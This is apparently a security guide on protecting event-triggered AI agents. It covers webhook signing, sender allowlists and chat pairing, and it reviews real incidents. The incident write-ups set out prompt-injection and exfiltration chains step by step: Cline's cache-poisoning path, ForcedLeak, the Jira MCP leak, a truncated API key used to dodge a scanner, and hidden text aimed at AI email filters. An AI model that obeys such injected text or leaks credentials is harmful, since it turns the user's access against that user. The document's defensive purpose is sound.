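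Of the 257 webhook providers in the sample, 8% use the Standard Webhooks headers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini interface. AI companies use the standard more often than other companies (17% against 5%), but are only slightly more likely to use HMAC-SHA256 (54% against 49%). Claude did the scoring, and staff who rechecked 136 scores agreed with 95% of them.

Ngrok's older survey of 100 providers found that 65% used HMAC and 16% used no authentication. About 30% had some protection against replays, and 8.5% let customers change keys without downtime. The two surveys covered different companies and defined signing differently, so the gap between 65% and 59% doesn't mean that signing has declined. Ngrok also found that about a tenth of the webhooks it worked with lacked essential documentation, such as how to encode the tag, and suspects that many developers give up and skip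 the check.

Nobody appears to have published how many receivers verify the signatures they get. Measuring this from outside would be hard, because a researcher would have to send forged events to other people's systems and see what happened. Downloads of the main Standard Webhooks package for JavaScript rose from 1.7 million in September 2025 to 118 million a year later, but automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and installing it doesn't show that anyone uses it correctly.

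### Receivers that accepted forged calls

The workflow tool n8n lets users build automations that start on outside events, such as Stripe payments. When a user set up the Stripe trigger, n8n created and stored a signing secret but didn't use it to check incoming calls. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21894 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, anyone who knew the webhook's address could send a made-up event of the right type and start the workflow. A forged payment notice could lead a shop's workflow to send goods nobody had paid for.

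The flaw affected versions from 0.150.0 until 2.2.2, which fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-jf52-3f2h-h9j5* (2026), which reproduces the advisory of 7 January 2026, rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10. Outsiders would have struggled to guess the address because it contained a long random identifier, but n8n users with access to the workflow could look it up.

The January fix was not enough, and the Stripe trigger needed another in June. MITRE's *n8n* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54308, covers both the Stripe trigger and one for Microsoft Agent 365. Neither trigger validated incoming requests before versions 2.25.7 and 2.26.2. The record gives no details of what was still wrong with the Stripe trigger after January.

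One forged request would have exposed either flaw. Before connecting the invoice agent, the company can test its receiver with five calls: one with a wrong tag, one with no tag, one with an old timestamp and two copies of a valid call. Only one of the five should start a run. The test is worth repeating after each update, particularly if somebody else maintains the receiver.

The test should also go through the same proxy as real traffic. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through chat services. Ten of the advisories concern failures to authenticate webhooks, from services including Slack, Discord and Twilio. Many involve exceptions for proxies or for requests from the same machine. An exception for local requests can be unsafe if a proxy on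 the machine forwards calls from the internet, because those calls can all appear to be local. It may still seem safe to a developer testing at home, when no one else can call from that machine. OpenClaw had 15 chat connections, each with its own code for checking webhooks, so a correct check in one did not protect the others.

In ServiceNow's case, the receiver did check a secret, but it was the same for every customer. Companies use ServiceNow to run their support desks, and its Virtual Agent interface accepts messages from outside chat services. According to AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, the connections ServiceNow added for AI agents had two faults. They all came with the same fixed credential, so anyone who learned it could call any customer's system where the connections were active. They also identified users by email address alone, with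 no password or second factor. An outsider with the credential could therefore act as an administrator by giving that administrator's email address.

Costello used this to reach an AI agent that could create records in any table, and had it create a new account with administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, sending its question to a preset address that the attacker couldn't see. This didn't stop the attack, because the attacker could wait about ten seconds and send an approval through the same channel.

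AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the credentials and removing the agent that Costello had used. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) gives ServiceNow's severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. The same record includes a January 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation.

Replacing the fixed credential with an HMAC signature would not have stopped the attacker if every customer had received the same key, because the attacker could have used that key to sign calls. A separate key for each customer would have kept outsiders from calling. But anyone who obtained a customer's key could still have acted as any of that customer's users because of the email matching. AppOmni therefore recommends a second factor whenever a connection links an outside caller to an account.

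## Choosing which people and systems may start the agent

On a public GitHub repository, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a bug report or a request. GitHub then sends an event that names the account. The event is new and correctly signed even if the account belongs to a stranger, so the receiver also needs an allowlist, a list of the accounts or systems that may start the agent, with all others refused. The makers of the coding tool Cline ran an agent without an allowlist for seven weeks and probably lost control of a software release as a result.

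### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow, which is an automated job that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. Whenever somebody opened an issue, this workflow started Claude to read it and respond. The workflow used Claude Code's GitHub Action, a ready-made component from Anthropic for running Claude in such jobs. The security researcher who found the flaw, Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, reproduces the two settings that mattered most:

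```
allowed_non_write_users: "*"
--allowedTools "Bash,Read,Write,Edit,Glob,Grep,WebFetch,WebSearch"
```

The first setting let any GitHub user start the job. The second gave Claude several tools, including Bash, which runs commands on the machine. The workflow also copied the issue's title directly into the prompt. Khan tested a title that presented installing a package as a necessary first step. Claude installed the package in every attempt on a copy of the repository, and the package could run any code its author chose.

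Few credentials were directly within reach. The job's GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but couldn't change the code, and the only other secret was a key for Anthropic's models. The valuable credentials belonged to a different job, which published a test version of Cline every night. But both jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Khan describes how a stranger could get from one job to the other:

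1. The stranger opens an issue with a title that gets Claude to run their code.
2. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the older entries.
3. The code saves altered files under the names that the nightly job looks for.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads those files and runs the stranger's code, which can read the publishing tokens.

Cline had three publishing tokens, one each for the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm, which distribute software to developers. Each token worked for Cline's main releases as well as its test versions, because the first two stores tie a token to the publisher and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

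Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without a reply from Cline's team. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. By then somebody else had found the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive to recover an issue opened on 28 January by an account named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L where "github" has an "i". The issue's title closely followed the test text in Khan's copy of the repository, which had been public.

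Cline then replaced its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. On 10 February, someone anonymously emailed Khan to say they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens. On 17 February, somebody used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. This version was available for about eight hours. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the program itself was identical to the previous release, and that an audit found no unauthorised releases in the other stores.

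The evidence connecting the January issue to the February release is strong but circumstantial. Bargury attributes both to the same unknown person with high confidence, but couldn't recover the code that the person's package downloaded. Bargury thinks the severity could hardly be higher, but Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considers the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Plate is right about the harm done, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

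Cline has removed its AI triage workflows and will give any future ones read-only access and no shell. Its publishing jobs no longer use the cache. It has replaced its stored npm token with a proof of identity that GitHub issues for each publishing run. Staff also have to test that old credentials have stopped working, because npm's management page had shown no active tokens while the stolen one still worked.

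The GitHub Action's default setting would have blocked "glthub-actions", which had no permission to change Cline's code. But it would also have blocked most people who report bugs, and Cline had built the workflow to answer them.

### What an entry should contain

The invoice agent has an easier task, because the company knows who its suppliers and staff are. Part of its list might look like this:

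| Service | Account | Event it may cause | Entry expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | accounts@norley.example | New message | 30 June 2027 |
| Support desk | User 30417 (Priya) | `ticket.created` | 31 March 2027 |
| Support desk | App 88 (contract reminders) | `contract.expiring` | 31 March 2027 |

The receiver starts the agent only if the service, the account and the event all match the same row of the allowlist. It refuses everything else, including event types that the support desk's vendor adds later and events with no identifiable account, such as those from GitHub's "ghost" user. An empty list should admit nobody, because if the code treated it as "no restrictions", an administrator who deleted the last row by mistake would open the agent to everyone.

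The account column contains the fixed number that the platform assigned to Priya. Her name is there only to help whoever reviews the list. On most platforms people can change their display names, and a username that one person gives up may become available to someone else, so a rule that matched "priya" could admit a stranger months after she left. When adding an entry, the administrator should copy the number from the platform's own records, because a search for a familiar name could turn up a lookalike account.

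Naming the event matters because one account can cause many kinds of event. Priya may comment on fifty tickets a day without wanting the agent to do anything. If her entry covers only `ticket.created`, neither her comments nor her edits to old tickets can start a run.

Bots need their own entries, because a bot's account identifies the program that acted but not the person who asked it to. For example, if a bot turns each submission to the company's website contact form into a ticket, adding that bot to the list would let every visitor to the website start the agent. The agent's own account should never be on the list, since its reply to a ticket could start another run, which would send another reply.

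Entries also need an expiry date, because people rarely remember to remove a supplier who has stopped trading with them. Checking all 200 suppliers once a year takes about four checks a week. When an entry expires, the supplier's next invoice should go to a person, who can renew the entry if the invoice is genuine. GitHub's agentic workflows, which run an AI agent from a file of written instructions, have a `stop-after` setting that turns off a workflow's triggers after a deadline. It suits a trial, but it applies to the whole workflow, so it can't remove individual accounts.

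### Email addresses and calendar invitations

For email, the company can list exact addresses or whole domains. Listing a domain is convenient because the list still works when a supplier replaces its clerk. But if each supplier had 30 mailboxes, 6,000 mailboxes could start the agent instead of 200, and an attacker would need to take over only one of them. Listing a public provider's domain, such as gmail.com, would admit anyone who opened an account there. The list for an agent that schedules payments should therefore contain only exact addresses.

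A whole-domain rule makes more sense for the company's own staff, for example if the agent only answers questions about expenses. The company controls who gets an address at its domain and can close it when somebody leaves.

Calendar invitations can also start an agent, and calendar software usually separates known senders from unknown ones. Google Calendar, for example, can automatically add invitations from everyone or only from senders the user knows. This works as a spam filter, but "known" can include anyone the user has emailed before, so one reply to a stranger may be enough to let that stranger start the agent. The receiver should compare the organiser with the same list of exact addresses it uses for email. An emailed invitation names its organiser in an attached calendar file, which DMARC doesn't check, so the code must also confirm that the organiser matches the verified From address.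 Organisers can change an event's description after people have accepted it, so an update needs the same check as a new invitation.

### Repository permissions on GitHub

GitHub already records each person's permissions in a repository, and an agent can use that record as its allowlist. By default, only people with write access, who can change the code, can start Claude Code's GitHub Action, according to Anthropic's guide *Security*. GitHub's *Frontmatter* gives a similar default for agentic workflows, which accept the roles admin, maintainer and write. Nobody has to maintain a separate allowlist, since a developer who loses write access can no longer start the agent.

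This gate works best when the agent can do no more than the people who start it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the app that connects Claude to GitHub requests permission to read and write code, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). Someone with write access can already do most of that by hand. If the maintainers also gave the agent a key to their production servers, every developer with write access could use that key through the agent, including those not meant to have it.

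One line of configuration can let anyone start the agent in either product. In Anthropic's Action, that line is `allowed_non_write_users`, the setting Cline used, which accepts a list of usernames or `"*"` for everybody. Anthropic labels it risky and recommends it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. The equivalent in GitHub's workflows is `roles: all`. A developer can also omit the sender check by accident by using Anthropic's simpler component, `claude-code-base-action`, which doesn't check who started it. An automated scanner rule, sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule*, flags any workflow file that contains Cline's setting.

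Some projects write their own condition for starting the agent. The router software project OpenWrt starts a Claude review only if a comment contains "/claude" and GitHub lists its author as an owner, member or collaborator. A note in OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review* describes these people as users with write access, but a collaborator may have only GitHub's triage role, which lets them manage issues but not change code. The Action's own permission check should block collaborators without write access, as long as OpenWrt's modified copy still includes it.

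A more serious error was in how the Action handled bots. Until January 2026, its permission check approved any account whose name ended in "[bot]". As RyotaK (2026) points out in *Poisoning Claude Code*, an app can open issues on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it, so administrators' control over which apps to install gave less protection than it seemed to. An attacker could create an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue on the target. The Action also checked that the account belonged to a human, but only when Claude was responding to a mention, so jobs that ran a fixed prompt skipped this check.

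RyotaK showed that an attacker could then have Claude copy credentials into the issue, where anyone could read them. The attacker could exchange these for a token that allowed changes to the repository's code. Anthropic used a job of this kind in the Action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the code that other projects were running. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 for severity.

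The Action now refuses bots unless the maintainers list them in the `allowed_bots` setting. Listed bots skip the permission check, so setting `allowed_bots` to `"*"` on a public repository brings back much of the old flaw. GitHub's `bots` setting is similar. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, an instruction file for the product, listed bots can start a workflow regardless of their role.

A developer with write access may start the agent on a page that contains strangers' comments, so Anthropic's Action and GitHub's agentic workflows also have settings for whose text the agent sees. In the Action, `include_comments_by_actor` limits the agent to comments from named people. On public repositories, GitHub's workflows by default show the agent only issues and comments from owners, members, collaborators and specifically trusted accounts. On private repositories they apply no filter by default,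 which is reasonable if only employees have access but less so if customers can open issues there.

### Chat accounts and chat rooms

A receiver for chat messages should check who sent a message rather than which conversation it came from. Anthropic's *Channels reference* covers a feature that lets chat messages reach a running Claude Code session. For Telegram, it tells developers to check the sender's ID, `message.from.id`, and not the conversation's ID, `message.chat.id`. The choice makes little difference in a private chat, but in a group, checking the conversation's ID would let every member send Claude instructions. Anyone who can add members to the group could then give a stranger access to the agent without changing the allowlist.

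Many bots also ignore group messages unless somebody mentions them by name. That prevents accidental runs, but anybody in the group can type the name, so it doesn't restrict who can start the agent.

People rarely know their own Telegram number, so both Claude Code and OpenClaw use a procedure called pairing. In Claude Code, the owner messages the bot, and the bot replies with a code. The owner approves the code in the Claude Code session, which adds the owner's number to the list of approved senders. Anthropic says that messages from anyone else are silently dropped.

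While pairing is on, strangers can also request a code. An owner expecting a colleague's request might approve a stranger's by mistake, since both show little more than a code and an account number. Anthropic therefore tells owners to restrict access to accounts on the allowlist once they have paired. According to a copy of the Telegram plugin's commands published by SharedContext, owners do this by changing the policy from `pairing` to `allowlist`.

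OpenClaw also defaults to pairing for direct messages on Telegram. To let everyone in, the owner has to set the policy to `open` and put `"*"` in the list of allowed senders, so a single mistyped setting can't open the bot to everyone. With both set, any Telegram account that finds or guesses the bot's username can command it. OpenClaw recommends this only for intentionally public bots with tightly restricted tools.

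OpenClaw also warns owners to list numeric user IDs rather than usernames, phone numbers or group IDs. Older configurations may still contain usernames, and the software has a repair command that tries to replace each one with a numeric ID. If a username has changed hands since the owner added it, the command could return the new holder's ID, so the owner should check each result with the person concerned.

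With iMessage in Claude Code, messages that owners send themselves get through automatically, and owners add other people by handle (a phone number or email address). Phone companies can reassign numbers that people give up, so phone number entries need an expiry date more than numeric IDs do.

People on a chat allowlist may be able to approve an agent's actions as well as request them. Some channels forward Claude's permission requests to the chat, and Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply there can approve them. A colleague added to ask about build failures could then also approve a command that deletes files. An attacker with that colleague's account could request an action and approve it too, much as Costello did at ServiceNow. If the agent can do real damage, it is safer to keep approvals in the terminal or on a channel that only the owner can use.

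| Product | Who can start it by default | Settings that loosen this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's GitHub Action | People with write access, no bots | `allowed_non_write_users`, `allowed_bots` |
| GitHub's agentic workflows | People with the admin, maintainer or write role | `roles: all`, `bots` |
| Claude Code's chat channels | Senders the owner has paired or added | No setting for everyone; the owner adds senders one by one |
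| OpenClaw on Telegram (direct messages) | Senders the owner has paired | `dmPolicy: "open"` with `"*"` in `allowFrom` |

Companies can also block Claude Code's channels altogether. Channels are off in Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans until an owner enables them, but developers who log in with an API key can use them by default.

### Agents that have to hear from strangers

A strict allowlist defeats the purpose of agents that must respond to strangers. A sales inbox has to accept messages from new customers, a support desk has to answer people who have never written before, and open-source projects depend on bug reports from users the maintainers have never met. The operators of these agents can have a person approve each event, hold unknown senders' messages in a queue, or let anyone start a run that has no privileges.

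Approval works well where a knowledgeable person looks at each item anyway. In GitHub's agentic workflows, maintainers can let the agent see a stranger's issue by adding a label, or a thumbs-up if they have turned on that option. A separate setting, `manual-approval`, makes the whole run wait for a person to approve it.

As with email, though, an issue can contain text that only the model sees. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) describes real injection attempts in public repositories, including instructions inside an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page. Anthropic's Action removes HTML comments and several other kinds of hidden text, but Anthropic warns that new tricks may appear. Approvers should be able to see exactly the text the agent will get.

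That text also has to stay the same after approval. Anthropic's Action ignores comments made after the event that started the run, but for runs that started with a label, it identified that event incorrectly. The flaw, which Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, demonstrated in a test, worked like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:01 | A maintainer adds the label "claude", which starts a run |
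| 10:02 | A collaborator with only the triage role posts a comment |
| 10:03 | The same collaborator removes the label and adds it again |

The Action should have excluded everything after 10:01. Instead it looked up the last time anybody had added the label, found 10:03 and included the collaborator's comment. In Jha's test, Claude then copied a value from that comment into a file and pushed it to the repository, on the maintainer's authority. The attack requires an insider, who must post the comment before the Action collects the discussion. Anthropic rated the attack 7.5 out of 10, and Jha knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August 2026. A simple defence for other agents is to save a copy of the text when the person approves it and give the agent only that copy.

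A holding queue suits an agent that only occasionally gets messages from strangers. The invoice agent might get a few a month from new suppliers, and a clerk has to check a new supplier before paying it anyway. A queue works less well for a sales inbox. If 60 new people wrote each day and each message took a minute to check, staff would spend an hour a day on the queue. An enquiry that arrived on Friday evening would wait until Monday, so the company would lose much of the benefit of an agent that answers immediately.

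The remaining option for busy public inboxes is to run the agent without privileges. GitHub's *Example* describes Repo Assist, a workflow that sorts new issues and passes work on. It can take only the actions that its maintainers have declared, such as adding a label or posting a comment. If a stranger's text causes the model to try to open a pull request, the system around the model blocks the attempt. Maintainers can also limit how often the workflow runs, so that a flood of issues doesn't use up their budget.

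GitHub describes Repo Assist as receiving all incoming content, but the recommended setting, `unapproved`, leaves some out. That level includes past contributors and people making their first contribution to the project, while GitHub's reference page puts users with no connection to the project at the lowest level, `none`. Someone who has only used the software and wants to report a bug would probably be in that last group. Maintainers who want to hear from such people have to choose `none` and also change `roles`, because the default doesn't let strangers start a workflow.

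If Repo Assist can add any label, an attacker might use an issue to trick it into adding the label that marks content as safe for a more powerful agent. The maintainers should exclude that label from the ones Repo Assist can add.

Removing every privilege is harder than it looks. Cline's triage job couldn't change any code, but it shared a cache with a job that could publish. The GitHub token in Anthropic's example workflow for labelling issues could also edit other people's issues, and RyotaK found that Claude could leak the token through a run summary that anyone could read. Microsoft found that Claude Code ran its shell in a protected environment without the secrets, but ran its file-reading tool outside that environment. A hostile issue could get Claude to read its own API key and drop the first seven characters so that GitHub's scanner wouldn't recognise it. Anthropic blocked this on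 5 May 2026.

Even a job that can only read and comment can leak private data. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration published by Noma Security in July 2026, in which a public issue steered an agentic workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted input and a way to send data out. It considers the ability to change things as dangerous as the ability to send data out. A public triage agent has to accept untrusted input and usually has to reply, so the part to remove is its access to private data.

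RyotaK advises against opening Claude's GitHub Action to everyone, even with few permissions. He has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system to Anthropic, which is good evidence against relying on that system alone. It is weaker evidence against designs that enforce the limits outside the agent. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub runs its agent in a separate container behind a firewall and keeps sensitive credentials in later jobs that the agent can't reach, so an agent that has been taken over can't reveal them.

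If the invoice company also wants to answer questions from the public, it should use a second agent with its own mailbox and no access to the ledger or payments. Adding strangers to the invoice agent's list would give them a way to reach the ledger and payments.

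## When a verified event carries hostile instructions

An allowlist controls which accounts can start the agent, but not what those accounts send. If an attacker takes over accounts@norley.example, or a clerk at Norley forwards a stranger's note, the invoice agent receives hostile text from an approved supplier. A harmless event can also lead the agent to open a web page or an old ticket that an attacker wrote.

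### Mail from a hijacked account

Suppose an attacker gets the password for accounts@norley.example through a fake login page. They find Norley's past invoices, copy the layout and send a new one with different bank details. They also hide text in the email to tell the agent that staff have already confirmed the change. Norley's own server sends and signs the message, so it passes every check the receiver makes.

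Fraud statistics rarely show how often this happens, because they combine hijacked accounts with forged and lookalike addresses. In 2024 the FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner to get money or data. Reported losses were about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. Microsoft detected nearly 9 million such attacks in April 2026, 3.4 million in May and 3.9 million in June, but its counts don't separate out hijacked accounts either.

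Most of the attacks Microsoft counted contained no request that an invoice agent could act on. Between 87% and 92% of the opening messages were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?", because the fraudsters wanted to start a conversation before asking for anything. By June, fewer than 0.4% asked for an invoice payment.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) searched 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations for phishing from hijacked employee accounts. About 14% of the organisations they sampled at random had at least one case in seven months, and about 11% of the attackers went on to take over another employee's account. At the same rate, about 28 of the company's 200 suppliers would have a hijacked account sending phishing within seven months. Far fewer would have the one mailbox on the supplier list hijacked, which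 is another reason to list exact addresses instead of whole domains.

An attacker with access to a mailbox can use the victim's AI assistant to search it. *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), from the email security company Barracuda, describes a demonstration in which the attackers asked Copilot about the victim's organisation and current conversations, then had it draft a message to the chief executive in the victim's writing style. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Copilot also created a rule that moved sign-in alerts to the Deleted Items folder, and the attackers ended up controlling the chief executive's account. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* notes that conventional defences missed the emails because they came from legitimate, authenticated accounts.

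Barracuda's demonstration targeted a person, but an attacker in Norley's mailbox could use the same method to find customers who process invoices automatically. Replies that always arrive within a minute, at any hour, would be a good clue.

### Infections that spread between agents

A hijacked agent can do the same damage as a hijacked mailbox. If hostile text gets the invoice agent to email the company's suppliers, the messages come from buyer.example's real server with a valid signature. The company is a customer, so the suppliers' allowlists probably include its address. Business partners tend to list each other, so an infection could spread through the connections that the allowlists permit.

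In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested a hostile email on email assistants they had built. The email told the model to copy the instructions into its replies. Each assistant also stored incoming mail and retrieved it when writing later messages, so one hostile email could affect replies to other people. The worm worked with Gemini Pro and GPT-4, both now obsolete, and the researchers did not release it on real mailboxes.

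In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler predicts a deliberate attack of this kind. The attacker would collect addresses in advance, wait until enough people had connected AI to their email, and then send an injection that steals data and forwards itself to each victim's contacts. Miessler also expects a quiet version, in which the attacker uses stolen credentials gradually, avoiding the mass password changes that a public leak would cause.

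Whether such an infection grows depends on how many new agents each infected one reaches. Suppose the invoice agent emails all 200 suppliers, 10% of them run an agent that accepts the message, and the injection works on 5% of those agents:

```
new infections = contacts × share with a reachable agent × success rate
               = 200 × 0.10 × 0.05
               = 1
```

If each infected agent infects exactly one other on average, the infection neither grows nor dies out on average. If twice as many suppliers ran agents, the number of infected agents would double at each step until the worm ran out of uninfected agents to reach. Once the company's own agent is infected, the company's sender checks don't change any of these numbers. If the agent could reply only to whoever wrote to it, it would reach one contact instead of 200, and that contact is probably infected already. This protection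 is weaker if the agent keeps old emails and uses them in later replies, as the assistants in the experiment did.

### Honest people and services that pass on a stranger's words

Priya's ticket, with the stranger's note pasted into it, shows how an honest employee can relay hostile text. Software relays such text far more often, because many business systems exist to collect text from outsiders and show it to staff.

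Error reports are an easily overlooked source of hostile instructions. Suppose a visitor to a company's website types instructions for an AI agent into the "Company name" field of a form and adds characters that crash the form. A monitoring service copies the field's contents into an error report and sends it as a signed webhook, which starts a coding agent to investigate. The signature is valid and the monitoring service is on the allowlist, but the instructions in the report came from an anonymous visitor.

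In June 2025, the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through a support ticket in Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support desk product. A support engineer had connected Claude to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The attack had four steps:

1. An outsider submitted a ticket that contained instructions for an AI model.
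2. The engineer asked Claude to deal with the ticket.
3. Claude followed the ticket's instructions and used the engineer's access to collect internal data.
4. Claude added the data to the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

Jira correctly recorded who had submitted the ticket, but Claude acted with the engineer's permissions, so the outsider obtained data that their own account couldn't open. Cato presented this as a risk of connecting models to tools in this way, not as a single bug that could be patched. It advised companies to give AI tools as few permissions as possible, and to block or raise an alert on MCP calls that create or edit records.

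Three months later, the AI security company Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce agents. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns an enquiry on a company's website into a sales record called a lead. Noma put instructions in the enquiry form's description field, which had room for 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent to handle the lead, it followed those instructions, looked up other customers' details and placed them in the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the details to the server at that address.

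Salesforce barred content from loading from unapproved domains, but its approved list included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought this domain for about $5. Salesforce has since regained control of it, and from 8 September 2025 it required Agentforce to send output only to trusted addresses. These fixes closed the route by which data left but did not stop a visitor's text from reaching the model, so an agent with another way to send data out could still leak it.

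| Case | Delivering service | Acting account | Content author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian demonstration | Jira Service Management | The outsider's customer account | The outsider |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce's web form | None, since the visitor is anonymous | The visitor |
| Invented error report | The monitoring service | The monitoring service's own app | The visitor who crashed the form |
| Priya's ticket | The support desk | Priya | The stranger |

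The form in the Salesforce row is risky to connect to an event-triggered agent because Salesforce records a default user, chosen by the administrator, as the creator of every lead that arrives through it. If the agent's receiver compared that name with its allowlist, it might find a trusted employee and accept text from anyone on the internet. The receiver has to check how the lead arrived as well as its recorded creator.

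In both the Atlassian and Salesforce cases, an employee's request started the model, as in EchoLeak. An event-triggered agent would not need one.

Email attachments can also carry text from a stranger. Microsoft describes a phishing campaign from June 2026 that reached more than 107,000 users at nearly 19,000 organisations. Each message carried a calendar invitation and a second email posing as a meeting recording. The outer message passed DKIM for its sending domain, which shows that nobody altered the attachment in transit, but not that the inner email is genuine. An agent that opened the attachment could see a convincing From line that the mail server had never checked. The campaign targeted people's computers, not their agents, but the same nesting would work for a prompt injection.

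### Material the agent fetches after it starts

Some triggers give the agent almost no text. A scheduled task, for example, might start every morning at eight and process all unread mail. The trigger's origin is not in doubt, since the company's own clock set it off, but the agent then reads whatever strangers sent overnight. The receiver has to apply the email checks to each message before the agent can read it, because checking only the event that started the run would let every message through.

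Links create a similar gap. Norley might send a genuine, signed invoice that links to payment terms on its website. DKIM protects the link in the email, but the page can change at any time. An attacker who gains control of Norley's website can rewrite the terms without access to Norley's mail. The page could also show ordinary terms to a clerk's browser and different text to the agent.

The agent might also look up sources inside the company, such as earlier tickets, notes in the ledger or documents on a shared drive. A hostile ticket that a clerk rejected in March could still be in the search index in October, when the agent looks for similar cases. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists knowledge bases, shared drives and web pages as places where an attacker can plant text for a model to retrieve. If the company stores the original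 author and verification result with each record, the agent's software can exclude records that would not have been allowed to start a run.

Coding agents fetch more content than most agents because they read documentation while they work. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports an example from Barracuda in which altered web documentation could make a coding assistant insert a line into login code to send credentials to an attacker. An allowlist of people could not prevent this, because the developer who asked for the code and the repository would both be genuine.

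### Attempts in real mailboxes

Attackers are already sending prompt injections by email. Touil (2026) reports in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* that Microsoft's email filter, Defender, caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks. The filter treats them as high-confidence phishing and so quarantines them.

Ordinary phishing is far more common. Microsoft detected 7.3 billion phishing emails from July to September 2026, which is about 2.2 billion every four weeks, or roughly 220,000 for each prompt injection. The comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different periods and customers. Microsoft said in a July notice that the injection filter is only for organisations with its more expensive security plans, and that it looks for attempts to extract information, discover an agent's tools or reveal its instructions. An injection that just asked the agent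 to approve an invoice might not match that description.

Hidden text alone is a poor basis for counting hostile instructions, because some senders use it only to get past filters, as in the loan offers sent through ActiveCampaign.

Many real injections also target security filters rather than agents. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their employer, Sublime Security, had been seeing were attempts to make AI security tools return a harmless verdict. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text instructing a model to classify the email as "benign". Other injections contain no instructions. In one example from Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're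 seeing in social media*, the attacker copied text from a legitimate newsletter into the email so that a filter would find it familiar.

These attacks still matter for the invoice agent if the company screens its mail with a language model. The screening model reads the hostile text first, and an attacker who fools it gets the rest of the message through to the agent.

Barracuda's October 2026 report describes emails aimed at both a person and an AI assistant. In one, the person saw a password-protected attachment and the password to open it, while hidden text could lead the assistant to describe the email as urgent or legitimate. In another real example, hidden text in an invoice told the assistant to add to its summary a fake priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that this turns a fraudster's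 request into a recommendation from a tool the employee trusts. Arntz also notes that the hidden text doesn't always reach the model, since tools extract email content differently.

According to Mascellino, the main sample had the same mailbox in its From and To lines and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past reputation-based filters. That pattern fits either a hijacked account sending mail to itself with the victims in blind copy, or a forgery like the internal-looking invoice fraud that entered through Microsoft's mail routing. Distinguishing the two would require the authentication results, which Barracuda's write-up doesn't include. In either case, the invoice agent's check on the signed To line would have held a blind copy.

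The campaign that Sublime Security found on 22 October 2026 is the most relevant because it combined invoice fraud with instructions for an agent that could act. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails to financial controllers with invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company. The sender posed as the controller's own chief executive or a co-founder, added an invented email thread and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

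The hidden part of the email was white text one pixel high, written in invisible Unicode characters. The decoded text contained instructions for the agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address that looked like an accounts-payable mailbox at the target's own company. The instructions did not include making a payment.

Forwarding the invoice would have helped it pass an origin check, because it would then have come from the financial controller's real account, with the controller's authority, instead of from an unknown outsider. If another agent processed the accounts-payable mailbox, its receiver would verify the acting account as an employee's, even though the fraudster wrote the content. Trent suggests that the attacker hoped an automated process would act on the forwarded message. It is unclear whether the mailbox existed at any of the targets.

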